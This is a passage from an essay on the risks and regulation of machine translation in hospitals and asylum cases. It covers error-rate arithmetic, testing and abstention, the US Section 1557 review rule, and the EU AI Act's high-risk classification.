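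A simple model helps to show when an unreviewed translation is better than nothing. Let b be the benefit of a usable sentence, c the damage from a harmful one, and p the probability that a sentence is harmful, with benefit and damage both measured against giving the patient no translation. The translation does more good than harm on average if

$$(1-p)\,b>p\,c,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \frac{c}{b}<\frac{1-p}{p}$$

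In 2019, Khoong and colleagues found potentially significant harm in 2% of Spanish sentences and 8% of Chinese ones. At those rates, translation is worthwhile if the damage from a harmful sentence is less than 49 times the benefit of a usable one in Spanish, or 11.5 times in Chinese. If 35% of sentences were harmful, the limit would be about 1.9 times.

Machine translation into Spanish is probably acceptable for advice on rest and fluids. It may not be for the dose of a blood thinner, because a mistake could be fatal. But a patient who can't read the English could also take the wrong dose, which reduces the extra harm from a bad translation, so it isn't obvious that deployment should be limited even here.

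This seems to me the best of the four objections.

The argument that an unreviewed translation is better than none justifies using one for urgent conversations, where people can repeat themselves, and for low-risk information in languages the system handles well. The argument is much weaker for written instructions that a patient will follow for weeks, because a hospital has a third option. It could hand over a machine translation marked as unreviewed and have a translator check it the next day.

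The objection also depends on the alternative really being nothing. A hospital that buys software in order to hire fewer interpreters can't use it.

### Practical measures

The most useful step is to test the system on the organisation's own text, separately for each language and kind of document, before relying on it. A single random sample is not enough, because if 5% of the text is out of domain, a sample of 300 sentences would contain only about 15 out-of-domain sentences.

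A tester needs about 300 sentences without a harmful error to be reasonably confident that the true rate of such errors is below 1%. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none in n sentences is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n ≈ 3/p. Testing every combination of eight languages and three kinds of document would require 7,200 sentences, which few hospitals could afford. They could start with the combinations where errors are most likely or most harmful, and stop early where the results are bad, for example if a system gets most of the first 30 Somali sentences wrong.

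The software should accept only text that test results show the system can handle. For anything else it should abstain, giving no translation and passing the sentence to a person. Abstention is useful only if someone is available to take over. Commercial models already abstain without anyone planning for it. In Anyaegbuna and colleagues' study, content filters blocked two of Kimi K2's 176 translations, probably because of words for body parts or diseases.

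A qualified translator should check critical text whatever the detector's score. The decision to have text checked has to depend on what would happen if the translation were wrong, so doses, warnings, consent forms and legal statements would always go to a translator.

Someone also has to keep checking the system after deployment, because the source text can change when a new department starts using it. Counting alarms isn't enough because, in the table above, an increase in the out-of-domain share from 0% to 5% raises the number of alarms by only 10% but the number of missed hallucinations by 83%. Regular checks of unflagged translations would measure the problem directly, but fewer than 1% of these translations would be hallucinations, so a sample of 100 would often contain none. It is probably cheaper to watch the source text for signs of change, such as new abbreviations or a rising share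 of unknown words.

### The US rule on critical text

US health care already has a legal requirement for one of these measures. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Its rule on language, which eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* reproduces as it stood on 20 July 2026, allows machine translation but requires a qualified human translator to review it in any of three situations:

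- the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care;
- accuracy is essential;
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

Almost every set of discharge instructions would meet at least one of these conditions. The rule applies to the text, whatever system translated it, so a hospital can't avoid review by switching from a narrow system to a broad one. This fits the evidence that both kinds can make harmful errors. But the rule doesn't require hospitals to test a system on their own text, limit what staff enter, or monitor the results.

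The law is less clear on spoken translation. A US hospital must offer a qualified interpreter when a patient needs one. Mondaq's *AI in Healthcare Translation and Interpretive Services* notes that the interpreter must have demonstrated proficiency in both languages and follow professional ethics, and that the rules do not clearly include or exclude AI. A hospital therefore could not safely treat a handheld device as a substitute for offering an interpreter.

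The rule also lets a hospital use a child or an unqualified adult to interpret temporarily in an emergency that involves an imminent threat, while it looks for a qualified interpreter. Otherwise, it may not use a child, and it may use an accompanying adult only if the patient asks and certain conditions are met. The clause on machine translation has no emergency exception. Read literally, the rule lets a hospital use a patient's ten-year-old in an emergency but not an unreviewed machine translation of a critical written instruction. That is hard to defend now that some systems translate Spanish about as safely as professionals do.

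The original reasons for the rule are also partly out of date. When the US health department, HHS, proposed the rule in 2022, it argued that every study it had reviewed found error rates too high for actual use, according to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*. The Seattle results don't support that argument for Spanish, although they strongly support it for Somali. A future version of the rule might reasonably use test results to set different requirements for each language.

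Two recent legal changes left the review requirement in place. In October 2025, a federal court struck down the parts of the 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. In its June 2026 notice of the ruling, HHS said it would keep enforcing the protections against discrimination by national origin, among others. In July 2026, HHS ended liability for disparate impact (unintended discriminatory effects) under its regulations for a different law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* explains that this change applies only to Title VI but leaves people with such claims practically no recourse under that law.

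Federal agencies are moving the other way. Harvard EELP's *Environmental Justice Tracker* records that in July 2025, after an executive order made English the official language, the Justice Department encouraged agencies to consider English-only services where the law allows and to save money with machine translation. Nextgov's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all* (2025) reports that the department's memo called for "responsible" AI but gave agencies little detail. The government's guide to translation technology still advised them to involve a human translator.

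The memo doesn't change the duties of hospitals and state agencies that receive federal money, according to the National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law*. A hospital may therefore have to get a translation reviewed, whereas a federal benefits office, whose letters can matter just as much, is under pressure to cut costs.

### The EU AI Act

The EU regulates AI systems mainly by their purpose. The AI Act places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, and one way a system qualifies is by having a purpose in one of eight areas. The areas, as listed by the law firm PLMJ, include law enforcement, asylum and the administration of justice, but translation isn't an area of its own.

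The EU postponed these requirements in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for the eight areas and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

Even then, many translation systems may be exempt, because a system in a listed area can fall outside the high-risk category if it performs only a preparatory task. *Recital 53 Supplementing human activity and pattern recognition* (ai-act-law.eu), part of the Act's explanatory text, gives "translation of initial documents" as an example, on the grounds that such a system's output can have only a very small effect on the assessment that follows.

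That reasoning is doubtful for asylum cases. The Afghan woman's written application was an initial document, yet a tool that changed "I" to "we" apparently created the discrepancy that counted against her. An official who reads only the translation will base the whole assessment on it. The reasoning is sounder when the translation only helps staff sort files and someone retranslates the important ones before a decision.

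The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) is meant to help with such cases. According to Freshfields, another law firm, the draft says that human involvement alone can't keep a system out of the high-risk category but may support the argument that the system's task is only preparatory. A quick look by an official who can't read the original would do little to support that argument.

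The table compares the two sets of rules for four uses. The EU entries are judgements, since translation itself isn't a listed use and the guidelines were a draft.

| Use | US Section 1557 rule | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital translates discharge instructions | A qualified translator must review critical text | Probably not high-risk |
| A nurse uses a translation device with a patient | The hospital must offer a qualified interpreter | Probably not high-risk |
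| An asylum office translates an applicant's statement | Doesn't apply | In a listed area, but possibly exempt as preparatory |
| A court translates a finished judgment | Doesn't apply | Probably not high-risk, as the judge has already decided |

The US rule is the stronger protection in hospitals. The AI Act could eventually do more for asylum seekers, because its high-risk category requires human oversight and monitoring, but only if regulators read the exemption narrowly.

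### Professional standards

Translators' own standards focus on the person who checks the output. The ISO 18587 standard, published in 2017, sets requirements for full human post-editing, in which a translator corrects machine output to the quality of a human translation, and for the skills of the people who do it. The standard is voluntary unless a contract or buyer requires it. Because it covers the correction process, compliance doesn't show that a system suits a particular kind of text.

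US government practice is similar where the stakes are high. The federal guide *Introduction to translation technology* describes how the State Department's language office combines translation software with glossaries and review by qualified professionals. It recommends the European Commission's eTranslation for getting the gist of a text or as a starting point for a human-quality translation.

Courts may accept much less. In a British asylum appeal that Lee describes, only the witness's daughter checked ChatGPT's translation. She may have checked it well, but the tribunal had no professional translation to compare it with. A requirement for "human involvement" therefore offers little protection unless it specifies who the human is and whether they can read both languages.
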